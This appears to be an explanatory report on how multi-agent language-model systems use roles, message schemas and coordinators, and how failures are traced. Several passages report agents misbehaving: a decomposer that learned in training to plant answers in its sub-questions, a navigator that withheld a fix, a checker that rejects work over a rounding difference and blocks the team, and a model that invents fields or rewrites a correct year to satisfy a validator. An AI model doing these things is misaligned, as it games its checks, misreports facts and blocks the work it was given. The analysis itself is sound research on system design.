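In one team, a decomposer had to split a hard question into simpler ones for a much smaller model, the solver, to answer. For a question about where a film's director was born, the decomposer might ask who directed the film and then where that person was born. The team's accuracy rose during training, but the share of the decomposer's questions that contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%, and the solver only had to copy the answer from those questions.

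In the other team, a reader had to answer yes-or-no questions from passages that a search tool had found. To test whether it used them, the researchers replaced each passage with one that implied the opposite answer. Before training, 86% of the reader's answers matched the new passage. After training, the reader was answering from memory, and only 54% of its answers matched, close to what it would have scored by ignoring the passages.

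Cao and colleagues then added a penalty for changes in the effect of the role prompt. For each possible next word $v$, given the text so far $h$, they measured this effect as

$$u(h, v) = \log p(v \mid h, \text{role prompt}) - \log p(v \mid h, \text{neutral prompt})$$

If $u$ is positive, the role prompt makes the word more likely. The penalty grows as these effects move away from their values before training, so the model can still learn the task, but training favors keeping its response to the role prompt. With the penalty, the decomposer mostly stopped revealing answers, and 86% of the team's improvement in accuracy disappeared.

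Enforcing roles therefore lowered accuracy here, whereas ATC improved task success. This is probably because the solver was very weak. A capable decomposer that answers the question itself is more likely to get it right than a tiny model working alone. ATC's teams also received no such training, so their agents were less likely to learn this kind of shortcut.

The shortcut still makes failures harder to trace. If the decomposer plants a wrong answer and the solver copies it, the log shows the solver giving the wrong answer. Cao and colleagues also argue that the team loses the advantages of dividing the work, such as handing sub-questions to cheaper models or auditing each step. A designer who needs those advantages has good reason to keep the decomposer in its role. Otherwise, it may be simpler to drop the solver and let the stronger model answer.

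### The case against narrow roles

Narrow roles can leave gaps, as the role contract at the start does. The checker must compare every figure with the filing, but the growth rate isn't in the filing because the calculator worked it out. If the calculator divides by the wrong year's revenue, the contract doesn't require the checker to redo the calculation. A generalist might have redone it without being told.

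Unfamiliar tasks cause a similar problem. Suppose a user asks about a private company that publishes no filings. A checker with the vague brief might compare the figures with a news report, but one with the contract can't do its job and must ask the system's owner or stop. Stopping is sensible if a wrong figure would be expensive, but it makes the system much less useful for quick estimates.

An agent may also follow its role too closely. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a kind of goal drift in which an agent puts its role's objective above the team's overall task. For instance, a checker that rejects a report over a rounding difference may obey its contract but make the team miss its deadline.

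Strict roles can also suppress useful ideas. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a navigator agent had to find relevant code for a planner. It also worked out a possible fix for the bug, which was not its job, but sent the planner only the code. The researchers labelled this as both disobeying a role and withholding information. A role definition that banned the navigator from thinking about fixes would have prevented the first fault, but the planner still wouldn't have received the idea. It would be better to let the navigator suggest a fix and leave the decision to the planner.

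ATC's results support allowing some overlap between roles. When Maliha and colleagues made the rewritten messages avoid every direction that belonged to another role, the mixed team's success fell from 76.4% to 69.8%. They also examined 100 turns in which agents' responsibilities legitimately overlapped. ATC's corrections did harm in 5.6% of cases at the usual setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, and in 18.4% at $\lambda = 2$, where they also removed more of the useful content.

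A role contract can allow this kind of overlap, as long as each important duty still has an owner.

### Roles that can change

Designers can also let roles change while protecting the parts that the team can't do without. Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, propose a system called SERO that adds and removes roles as it practises on a set of tasks. Each role has a card that records its prompt, area of expertise, way of communicating and type, and whether the system may remove it. Every change must preserve five structural contracts:

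- **Capability:** at least one role covers each required kind of expertise.
- **Communication:** the roles can exchange messages in an order and form that works.
- **Validation:** a role that can find errors remains available when the system uses a repair step.
- **Aggregation:** one protected role produces the final answer.
- **Output protocol:** the answer has the format that the user or test requires.

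These contracts apply to the whole team, whereas ATC's apply to individual agents. They could prevent some gaps, since SERO can't delete the last role with a required skill, but they only protect skills the designer thought to list.

For each practice task, a small controller proposes adding a role, removing one or making no change. SERO rejects any proposal that would break a structural contract. It then runs the same task $x$ with the current set of roles, $\mathcal{P}$, and the proposed set, $\mathcal{P}'$, and compares their scores:

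$$R = s_x(\mathcal{P}') - s_x(\mathcal{P})$$

SERO keeps the change if the improvement is large enough and otherwise restores the old roles. It also reruns some tasks with one role missing and records how much the score drops, which shows which roles are useful. It uses this record, which Ge and Guo call credit, to choose the roles for each new task.

Ge and Guo tested SERO on planning problems, questions about tables, and olympiad maths and physics. Its average score was 1.5 points above the best alternative with GPT-4o-mini and 5.5 points above it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8b, it was 0.7 points below a fixed team that the researchers had designed by hand.

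Changing the roles seems to have contributed little to these gains. Freezing the roles but keeping the rest of SERO lowered scores by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, and removing the protection for essential roles lowered them by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Removing the credit system lowered them by up to 13 points, so choosing the right roles for each task mattered much more than inventing new ones. With all three models, changing roles at random led to a lower average score than leaving the original roles alone.

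The study therefore supports changing roles carefully more than it supports changing them often. It also provides little evidence about unforeseen tasks, because SERO practised on the same kinds of problems it was later tested on. A developer using such a system should record which version of each role card was in force during a run, because an investigator might otherwise judge an agent by duties it didn't yet have.

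### Teams with no assigned roles

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams without roles have trouble using their members' strengths, as we would expect if roles matter. Each team had four agents of equal status, which discussed a problem for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. For difficult maths, science and general knowledge questions, the teams combined models ranging in ability from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

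The researchers compared each team with its best member using the relative gap

$$\frac{\text{best member's score} - \text{team's score}}{\text{best member's score}}$$

A team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% has a gap of 25%, because the 20-point shortfall is a quarter of the best member's score. Across five benchmarks, the gaps ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%, even though the researchers had told the teams which agent was most expert on each problem.

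In a separate test, teams ranked items by their usefulness for surviving at sea, and one agent had the reasoning behind an official expert ranking. Telling the others who this agent was helped only a little, so not knowing who the expert was wasn't the main problem. The agents tended to settle on a compromise between the expert's view and their own, and larger teams did this more.

These results show that calling an agent an expert isn't enough to make a team use its knowledge. Pappu and colleagues didn't test a team with assigned duties, so we can't tell from their results whether strict roles would solve the problem. The voting rule also mattered, because the expert had one vote in four and the others could outvote it however good its argument was. A role contract could give the expert the final decision and require the others to send it their evidence. But the designer would first have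 to know which agent is the expert, and on these benchmarks the expert changed from one question to the next.

Compromise also protected the team from sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell, because the other agents diluted its influence too. A contract that gave one agent the final decision would remove this protection if that agent were the saboteur or were wrong.

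## What should a structured message contain, and what can it not fix?

Under its role contract, the checker accepts only drafts that name a source for every figure. If agents write to one another in free text, a draft may name its sources, hint at them or leave them out. A *message schema* is a fixed list of fields that a message must contain before the next agent may read it. The fields are typed, meaning that each accepts only one kind of content, such as a year or a page number.

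### The wrong revenue figure in two formats

Suppose the retriever in the revenue example again finds the 2023 figure of $32 million and sends the calculator a free-text message, "According to the annual report, revenue rose from $32 million to $50 million." The calculator treats these as the figures for 2024 and 2025, because the user asked about those years, and computes growth of 56.25% instead of 25%.

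The retriever's sentence is true, since revenue rose from $32 million in 2023 to $50 million in 2025. But the retriever never stated a year, so an investigator could blame it for leaving the year out or blame the calculator for assuming one.

With a schema, the retriever has to send each figure in a message like this one:

| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID | M7 | Harness |
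| Parent message | M3 (the request for 2024 revenue) | Harness |
| Task | T1 (revenue growth, 2024 to 2025) | Harness |
| Sender | Agent A | Harness |
| Role | Retriever | Harness |
| Claim | Revenue was $32 million | Agent |
| Fiscal year | 2024 | Agent |
| Source | Annual report, page 41 | Agent |
| Assumptions | None | Agent |
| Status | Final | Agent |

A validator, which is ordinary code, checks the message before the calculator reads it. The validator is most likely to reject this message over the fiscal year. If the retriever leaves the year out or writes "last year", the validator sends the message back. If the retriever writes 2023, the field is correctly formatted, but a validator that also looks up the parent message, M3, can reject the message because M3 specifies 2024.

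In this case the retriever wrote 2024, so the message passes both tests and the calculator still gets 56.25%. If $y_m$ is the year in the message, the validator has checked that $y_m$ is a year and that

$$y_m = y_{\text{request}}$$

The message is true only if $y_m = y_{\text{source}}$, and here $y_{\text{source}}$ is 2023. The source field makes this much quicker to check, since it gives the page number and the checker doesn't have to search the whole filing, but someone or something still has to open page 41 and read the year.

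The schema helps more after the failure. An investigator can follow the parent-message fields from the final paragraph back to the growth rate and then to M7, where the sender field names agent A. Page 41 shows the figure under 2023, so M7, unlike the free-text sentence, contains a false statement with a known author. The calculator did nothing wrong by relying on it.

The harness should fill in the sender and the identifiers because it can identify the agent it called. If a model fills in its own sender field incorrectly, the log will attribute its message to the wrong agent. The agent has to fill in the other fields. The status field indicates whether the calculator may rely on a figure yet, and the retriever can use the assumptions field to state, for example, that the company's fiscal year ends in June.

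### From required documents to shared protocols

Structured messages are older than language models. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two early standards for software agents, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language and the Agent Communication Language. Both defined what had to be true before an agent sent each type of message, and what effect the message should have. Agents built on language models mostly don't use such rules, because they can write to each other in English.

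MetaGPT brought some of the structure back in 2023. Its agents had to produce standard documents, such as a list of requirements and a system design, before any agent wrote code. They published these to a shared message pool, and each agent took the kinds of message its role needed. A missing design was therefore easy to notice. But a required document can have every heading and still contain a bad design, just as M7 has the wrong year.

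MetaGPT's formats belonged to one system, but two newer standards aim to work across systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. In *A2A and MCP*, the A2A project recommends using both this way.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

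MCP has fairly strict rules for the outer format of a message. Every message must follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a format in which each request has an identifier. Each tool must publish a schema for its inputs, and the server (the program that runs the tool) must validate those inputs. The rules for results are looser. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an output schema is optional. If a tool has one, the server's results must follow it, but the client (the program on the agent's side) only "should" check that they do.

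The MCP specification guarantees less than Davis, who writes about developer tools at GitHub, claims. Davis calls MCP the "enforcement layer" for structured messages and says that with it agents can't invent fields or leave out required inputs. But a tool's input schema can allow extra fields, and a client that never validates results still complies with the protocol. MCP's output schemas also apply only to what a tool returns to an agent, so they don't cover what the retriever writes to the calculator unless the developer makes one agent a tool of the other.

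The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes several changes that affect tracing. It removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to keep track of earlier calls. If a task spans several calls, such as adding items to a shopping basket, the tool returns a basket number that the model must include in its next call. This should make logs easier to follow because the link is recorded in the calls themselves, although a model can copy the wrong number. The new version also documents a convention for attaching trace identifiers, which let developers connect a call to the run it belongs to. Identifying the client in each request is recommended but not required.

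A2A is younger. Google announced it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates version 1.0 to March 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes that version as the first stable specification. Two maintainers were still presenting it in September at the developer conference AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026). Version 1.0 added signatures to the "Agent Card", the file in which an agent describes itself to others. A signature helps show who published the card, but not whether the agent's later messages are true.

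Google Cloud's *Message*, a developer reference page, describes a message format with a required message identifier, an identifier for the wider context and an optional task identifier. The format also has a "role" field. In Docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-types 0.4.1*, a code library for A2A, the role is either "user" or "agent", so it shows only which side of the exchange sent the message, not whether the sender was acting as, for example, a retriever or a checker.

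The table compares the two protocols with the fields in M7.

| Field in M7 | MCP (July 2026) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID | Required for requests | Required |
| Parent message | Optional trace identifiers | No field listed in Google Cloud's reference |
| Task | Left to the tool's designer or an extension | Optional |
| Sender | Client software should identify itself | "User" or "agent" |
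| Role in the team | Not standardised | Not standardised |
| Claim, year, source, assumptions, status | Left to each tool's schema | Left to the agents' developers |

A message that reads "revenue rose from $32 million to $50 million" can therefore comply with A2A. This is sensible for a general standard, since agents that book flights don't need a field for the fiscal year. But a developer who adopts either protocol still has to design the fields needed to catch or trace the revenue error.

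A2A also limits how far a trace can go. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is written for "potentially opaque" agents, which work together without access to each other's internals. If the retriever belongs to another company, the investigator may find M7 in the log but be unable to see which search produced it.

### How Barrak's blame rule works

Barrak tested whether a structured handoff improves results as well as traceability. His planner, executor and critic each ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro, in eight combinations. They answered 127 programming questions from PythonIO, 283 logic questions from LogiQA and 263 exam questions from AGIEval.

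The planner sees only the question and proposes an answer. The executor sees the question and the planner's answer, and the critic sees the question and both earlier answers. The critic's answer is final. For any wrong final answer, the rule first asks whether the executor was right, in which case it blames the critic. If the executor was wrong, it asks whether the planner was right, in which case it blames the executor. Otherwise it blames the planner. Here are some examples for a question whose correct answer is B:

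| Planner | Executor | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Nobody blamed; the executor repaired an error |
| B | B | C | Critic blamed |
| A | B | A | Critic blamed |
| B | A | C | Executor blamed |
| A | A | A | Planner blamed |
| A | C | D | Planner blamed |

The first few rows are reasonable. For example, when the answers are A, B and A, the critic receives a correct answer but reverts to the planner's wrong one.

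The last row is much harder to defend. The planner answered A, but the team's final answer was D, which the critic came up with by itself. The rule doesn't mark the executor or the critic as harmful, because neither spoiled a correct answer. Yet the executor rejected the planner's answer, so it might well have rejected a correct one too. Deciding whether the planner's mistake was decisive would require replacing A with B and running the other two agents again, but the rule only compares saved answers.

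One of Barrak's main findings is that most failures the team couldn't recover from began with the planner. But if a question is too hard for every model on the team, the planner is blamed only because it went first. There are probably many such questions, since models' errors overlap so much.

The rule also needs the correct answer, so it can't run on a live question from a customer. Barrak acknowledges this and suggests substitutes, such as checking whether the answers agree, adding a verifier agent or running software tests. Relying on agreement is risky. If the three answers are A, A and B, and B is correct, a rule based on agreement would blame the critic for repairing the mistake.

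### Did the structured handoff cause the gains?

Barrak compared each combination of models with a simple pipeline, in which agents passed on their answers without the structured handoff. The gains ranged from close to zero to very large. The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the 24 comparisons.

| Planner, executor, critic | Benchmark | Simple | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Claude, Claude | PythonIO | 61.42 | 97.64 |
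| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | PythonIO | 71.65 | 98.43 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | PythonIO | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | PythonIO | 99.21 | 98.43 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | AGIEval | 57.41 | 77.19 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | AGIEval | 88.97 | 86.69 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | LogiQA | 79.58 | 79.51 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | LogiQA | 71.48 | 71.38 |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in five. The losses are too small to need much explanation, though Barrak suggests that strict handoffs sometimes leave later agents too little flexibility, which could account for them. The loss on PythonIO is one question, and the largest loss, on AGIEval, is six. The two losses on LogiQA may not be real, because the percentages fit 284 questions for the simple pipeline and 283 for the structured one, and in both cases the simple pipeline got exactly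 one more question right.

The large gains need more scrutiny because the comparison changes the message format, the validation and the amount of information together. Barrak's account of the method says that the structured handoff records what each agent received and answered, and that the configurations are otherwise the same. Recording alone couldn't raise accuracy by 36 points. He adds in his results that the handoff validates each agent's output and passes it on in a consistent format. The critic also receives both the planner's and the executor's answers, whereas an agent in the simple pipeline receives only the current answer. The paper doesn't list the fields of the structured message.

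The planner's results suggest that something else changed too. The planner goes first, so no handoff can have affected its answer, and it should do about as well as the same model working alone. But on PythonIO, two of the three models did far better as planners.

| Model | PythonIO: alone | PythonIO: as planner | LogiQA: alone | LogiQA: as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 99.2 | 99.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
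| Claude | 53.5 | 96.1 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | 89.0 | 67.5 | 71.4 |

Claude made 15 errors as planner on PythonIO across three combinations of models. Even if all 15 came from the all-Claude team, its planner answered 112 of the 127 questions correctly (88.2%), while the simple all-Claude pipeline scored 61.42%. So at least 27 points of the 36-point gain were already present in the planner's answers, before any handoff between agents. On LogiQA, where the models did about as well alone as they did as planners, most of the gains are close to zero.

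It is unclear what made the planners better. Their prompts may have been clearer. The program may also have failed to read some correct answers until the structured version made the agents write them in a consistent format, which would be a benefit separate from better cooperation. Barrak also introduces the Claude model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reports results for Claude Sonnet 4. If different tests used different versions, that could explain part of Claude's improvement, but not GPT-4o's. Barrak reports releasing the prompts and logs, so someone could check by comparing the prompts for the planner and the single model.

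Some of the gain may still come from the handoff. In the simple pipeline on PythonIO, the team's accuracy was always close to that of its last model working alone. With two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o, the team got 71.65%, although Gemini alone got 99.21%, so GPT-4o apparently answered many questions from scratch and overruled correct answers. In the structured version, the same team got 98.43%. GPT-4o's better performance as a planner suggests that it could have reached about 89% without help, and the other 9 points may come from making better use of Gemini's answers. Similarly, in the all-GPT-4o team on AGIEval, the planner was right 59.5% of the time but the team finished at 77.19%, so the later agents must have corrected many errors.

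However, none of the structured pipelines did much better than the best single model. Gemini alone scored 99.21% on PythonIO, and no team beat that. On AGIEval and LogiQA, the best teams got three more questions right than Gemini. (The LogiQA comparison uses the 85.51% that Barrak gives in the text for one team, because the 82.28% in his table doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions.) A developer with these tasks could use Gemini alone, and then only one agent could be responsible for an error.

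A fairer test of structured messages would vary only the format and keep the prompts, models, information passed on and number of tokens the same. Maliha and colleagues came closer to this by adding a role field to each message, which raised success by 3 to 4 points. That is a believable effect for a little structure, and much smaller than Barrak's best result.

### Can a format reveal what another agent needs?

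Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard formats can make agents work out what their teammates need to know. In the phone app run, for example, both agents could have followed a schema with "action" and "result" fields and kept exchanging valid messages while the supervisor still lacked the username format.

Required fields let the designer specify in advance, for every run, some of what one agent needs from another. If the schema rejects a figure without a year, the retriever doesn't have to realise that the calculator needs one. Davis suggests a similar approach for actions, in which an agent must choose from a short list, such as assigning an issue, closing it as a duplicate or requesting more information. A request for more information must list what is missing. An agent that can't finish its part then has an obvious alternative to guessing.

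Required fields are especially useful for limits that must carry through several handoffs. Suppose every delegated task must include a spending limit, and the validator rejects any limit higher than the one in the parent message. The $10,000 cap in the earlier example of scope distortion would then have reached the second agent. The validator doesn't have to interpret the contract, because it only compares two numbers.

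But the designer has to foresee the problem. Someone who had thought of the username format could have added a field for it or put it in the supervisor's prompt. The assumptions field is meant for problems nobody foresaw, and it is the weakest field in M7 because "none" is always a valid entry. A retriever that doesn't notice it has read the wrong column will not list that among its assumptions.

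A required field can also lead a model to make something up. If the source field must contain a page number and the retriever no longer has it, the easiest way to get the message accepted is to supply a plausible number. The schema should therefore accept "unknown" for any field that an agent may be unable to fill in accurately, and the next agent's role contract should state what to do when it receives that value.

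Both sides of this argument seem right, but about different failures. Structured formats are good at getting agents to provide information the designer knows to ask for. When a teammate needs other information, either the agent has to notice or the teammate has to ask. Rigid messages may make asking harder if the schema has no place for a question.

### What structure costs

Extra fields take up tokens, and agents may read them many times. Suppose a schema adds 100 tokens to each of 40 messages, and every agent rereads the whole shared history before writing. The extra reading comes to $100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 39)$, or 78,000 tokens. The harness can avoid most of this by keeping the identifiers in the log and showing the calculator only the claim, the year, the source and the status.

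Barrak reports that his structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and took up to ten times as long, with typical times rising from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25 seconds. These figures compare three model calls with one, so they are very weak evidence of how much the format itself adds to cost or time.

Typed fields also lose nuance. Suppose the retriever found the $32 million in a scanned table whose column heading was hard to read. In free text it might have written "probably 2024". The year field accepts only a year, so the retriever would enter 2024 whether or not the heading was legible. The designer can add a field for confidence, or a short free-text note, but the validator can't check what the note means.

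Zhou and colleagues argue that free text loses too much information, because different internal states of a model can produce the same sentence. The agent that reads the sentence can't recover the original state exactly, and they say the errors build up over a long exchange. They therefore regard MCP and A2A as only a partial improvement, since both still carry human language. But if they are right, typed fields have the same problem, because a schema allows fewer possible messages than English does. Most handoffs also don't require the full internal state. The calculator can divide two numbers without reconstructing the retriever's state, as long as it has the right numbers and the right years. And as Zhou and colleagues accept, human language lets people read what the agents are doing, which is useful to an investigator.

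Finally, a validator can reject messages that are correct. For example, some companies have fiscal years that run from July to June, so a retriever that writes "2024/25" may be more accurate than the schema allows. Even if a validator wrongly rejects only 2% of messages, a run with 40 handoffs has about a 55% chance ($1 - 0.98^{40}$) of at least one wrongful rejection.

How the system responds to a rejected message matters more than the delay. MCP's specification recommends returning validation errors to the model so that it can correct itself, for example when a departure date must be in the future. This often works well, but a model can also satisfy the validator by changing "2024/25" to "2024", which turns a correct message into a misleading one that passes every check. Davis recommends retrying, repairing or escalating an invalid message. For a figure that will reach a customer, it would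 be safer to allow one retry and then ask a person. The harness should also log the rejected message, because otherwise an investigator will see only "2024" and conclude that the retriever misread the filing.

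## When should one coordinator do the high-level reasoning?

Role contracts and message schemas let an investigator see what each agent had to do and what it passed on. The agents still have to decide which of them does what, whether the results are good enough, and when to stop. When they work as peers, they make these decisions in conversation, and it may be impossible to tell which agent made them. If one coordinator makes them all, failures are easier to trace, but whether the work also improves depends heavily on the task.

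### How a coordinator runs a task

The coordinator in Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) keeps two written records. The *task ledger* holds the facts and the overall plan, and the *progress ledger* covers the individual steps.

Suppose a user asks this team how fast the company's revenue grew from 2024 to 2025. The coordinator first lists the facts it has, the facts to look up (the two revenue figures), the facts to work out (the growth rate) and its educated guesses. If the model remembers a revenue figure from its training, it lists that figure as a guess, which the team can use if the search fails. The coordinator then reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary English that assigns each step to one of them.

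Before every step, it answers five questions:

- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is looping or stuck, the coordinator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes 2, the coordinator abandons the current attempt, considers what went wrong, updates its facts and guesses, and revises the plan. The workers then clear their histories and start again. The run ends when the coordinator judges the request satisfied or reaches a limit on time or attempts. The coordinator then reads the whole transcript and gives an answer or its best guess.

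The workers make much smaller decisions. The web agent turns each request into a single browser action, such as a click, and reports what the page now looks like. Fourney and colleagues compare this arrangement to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but can't touch the computer. The worker that runs code doesn't use a language model.

Having one coordinator do the high-level reasoning lets us trace each decision to the agent that made it. If the progress ledger shows that the coordinator asked for "2024 revenue" and the web agent returned the 2023 figure, the web agent made the mistake. But the coordinator is at least partly responsible if its request was ambiguous, such as "the earlier revenue figure".

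However, all five questions are about progress, not whether the facts are true. Suppose the web agent returns $32 million and labels it 2024. The coordinator records it as a fact, has another worker calculate the growth, and sees that the request is satisfied. The team never loops or gets stuck, so the counter stays at zero and the user receives 56.25%. A designer who wants the coordinator to check sources has to add that duty explicitly. Fourney and colleagues also treat the plan as a hint that neither the coordinator nor the workers must follow exactly.

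*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a team of agents for mathematical research, uses a stricter ledger. Each entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status, and software continuously checks that every pending task has an owner. This would prevent a team from listing "check the 2024 figure" without assigning it to anyone. It wouldn't help if no agent had listed the check.

### Does a coordinator improve results?

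The broadest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested the five arrangements in 260 configurations, on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Within each benchmark, all configurations used the same tools and task prompts. The table shows average success rates in percent, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Task (benchmark) | One agent | Coordinator | Peers |
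|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1 (+80.8%) | 60.9 (+74.5%) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9 | 62.1 (−1.2%) | 66.4 (+5.6%) |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 31.9 (+0.2%) | 34.7 (+9.2%) |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 (−50.3%) | 33.2 (−41.5%) |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 50.6 (−3.1%) | 49.4 (−5.4%) |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 27.8 (−19.2%) | 32.2 (−6.5%) |

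The coordinator's team did best only on financial analysis. Even there, most of the gain seems to come from dividing the work rather than from the coordinator. Three independent agents beat the single agent by 57%, while the coordinator's team beat the peers by 2.2 percentage points, or about one question in 50.

Traces from the two extreme cases show why the results differ so much. In the planning benchmark, agents craft objects in Minecraft. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The coordinator gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting job was necessary. A financial question, like the earlier merger report, splits into separate jobs much more naturally.

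A task's difficulty seems to matter less than whether it can be split into parts. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.407) and planning (0.419) scored almost the same despite their opposite results.

### What the coordinator costs

Kim and colleagues measure overhead by the extra turns a team takes:

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%$$

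A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the coordinator's team took 27.7, an overhead of 285%. The overhead was 263% for peers and 515% for a coordinator whose workers could also message each other. (Kim and colleagues also describe these percentages as message counts, but they match the turns.)

The study was supposed to give every arrangement the same computing budget, but it probably did not. The appendix limits a single agent to 10 steps per task, whereas three workers taking three steps each in five rounds can take 45. The single agent and the coordinator's team also had almost the same average success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the two can't have used the same number of tokens.

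A fairer comparison might therefore be between the coordinator and one agent that tries several times. Three attempts at a financial question would take about 22 turns, fewer than the coordinator's 27.7. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be $1 - 0.651^3$, or 72%, compared with the coordinator's 63%. The real figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its errors and someone would have to recognise the right answer. But extra computation could still account for a large part of the gain.

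### Is 45% the point where teams stop helping?

According to Kim and colleagues, extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The journal version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), keeps this threshold but describes it as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

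The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on the software and terminal benchmarks. The published scores reproduce this figure if each model's best team counts. But the best of four team scores, each from only 20 tasks, will often beat a low single-agent score by luck alone. For the coordinator's team alone, the threshold predicts 12 of the 16 cases correctly. In the other four, the single agent scored below the threshold, but the coordinator's team did no better.

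The statistical support is also weaker than it appears. In the study's regression, the threshold depends on a term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. This term is significant before correction ($p = 0.004$), but not after accounting for the 260 results coming from just six benchmarks ($p = 0.105$) or after correcting for the 19 terms tested ($p = 0.084$). Kim and colleagues say that the finding survives both corrections, but the term that survives is the single agent's score by itself. Its coefficient is positive, which shows only that teams do well where single agents do well.

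The rule is still reasonable advice, since an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves less for a team to improve. It is a much less reliable reason to *add* a coordinator. Of the three benchmarks where the average single-agent score was below 45%, the coordinator helped a lot on one, made no difference on another and hurt performance on the third.

### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a team with a coordinator amplifies them only 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

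The two figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. Each arrangement has one figure, which applies to every benchmark. To find out how often a team fails compared with a single agent, one needs the ratio of their error rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks that succeed. The coordinator cut failures by 43% on financial analysis ($0.369/0.651 = 0.57$) and raised them by 66% on planning ($0.718/0.432 = 1.66$), although its trace-level figure was 4.4 for both.

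Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for the coordinator and 0.98 for peers. These averages match the four benchmarks other than software and terminal tasks. By this measure, a coordinator is only modestly safer than independent agents and no safer than peers.

A separate count of error types is more favourable to the coordinator. In 8.3% of cases, its team left out information it had already established, compared with 11.2% for peers and 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. The coordinator's team also contradicted itself less. An agent that reads every worker's results is well placed to notice that one has dropped a figure or that two disagree.

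### How far the results carry over

The software and terminal results are the least certain. With 20 tasks per model, each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. More than half of the coordinator's decline on terminal tasks comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 9 of the 20 tasks alone and 2 with a coordinator. GPT-5 went the other way, from 6 to 9. (Kim and colleagues also say that eight models took these two benchmarks, but the averages include a ninth, Gemini 3 Flash.)

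The full equation explains a modest part of the variation in results it was not fitted to ($R^2 = 0.373$). A version with just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains almost as much (0.360), so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

Most of the models belong to the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so the findings may already be out of date. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web browsing, where the coordinator had previously made no difference. A team with a coordinator raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The equation predicted that a coordinator with peer links would work best for all three models, but that setup was not the best for any of them.

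The study's largest gap on accountability is that it didn't vary how broad the agents' roles were, so we can't tell from it whether a coordinator makes up for general-purpose roles or works better with narrow ones.

### Comparing arrangements with the same information

Even matching budgets perfectly wouldn't show whether coordination caused a gain. Three workers have separate histories and can together read more than a single agent, so a team may do better because it has more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to remove this problem by comparing five ways of organising the agents with the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, and with web search switched off.

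The agents forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It splits into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2 = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

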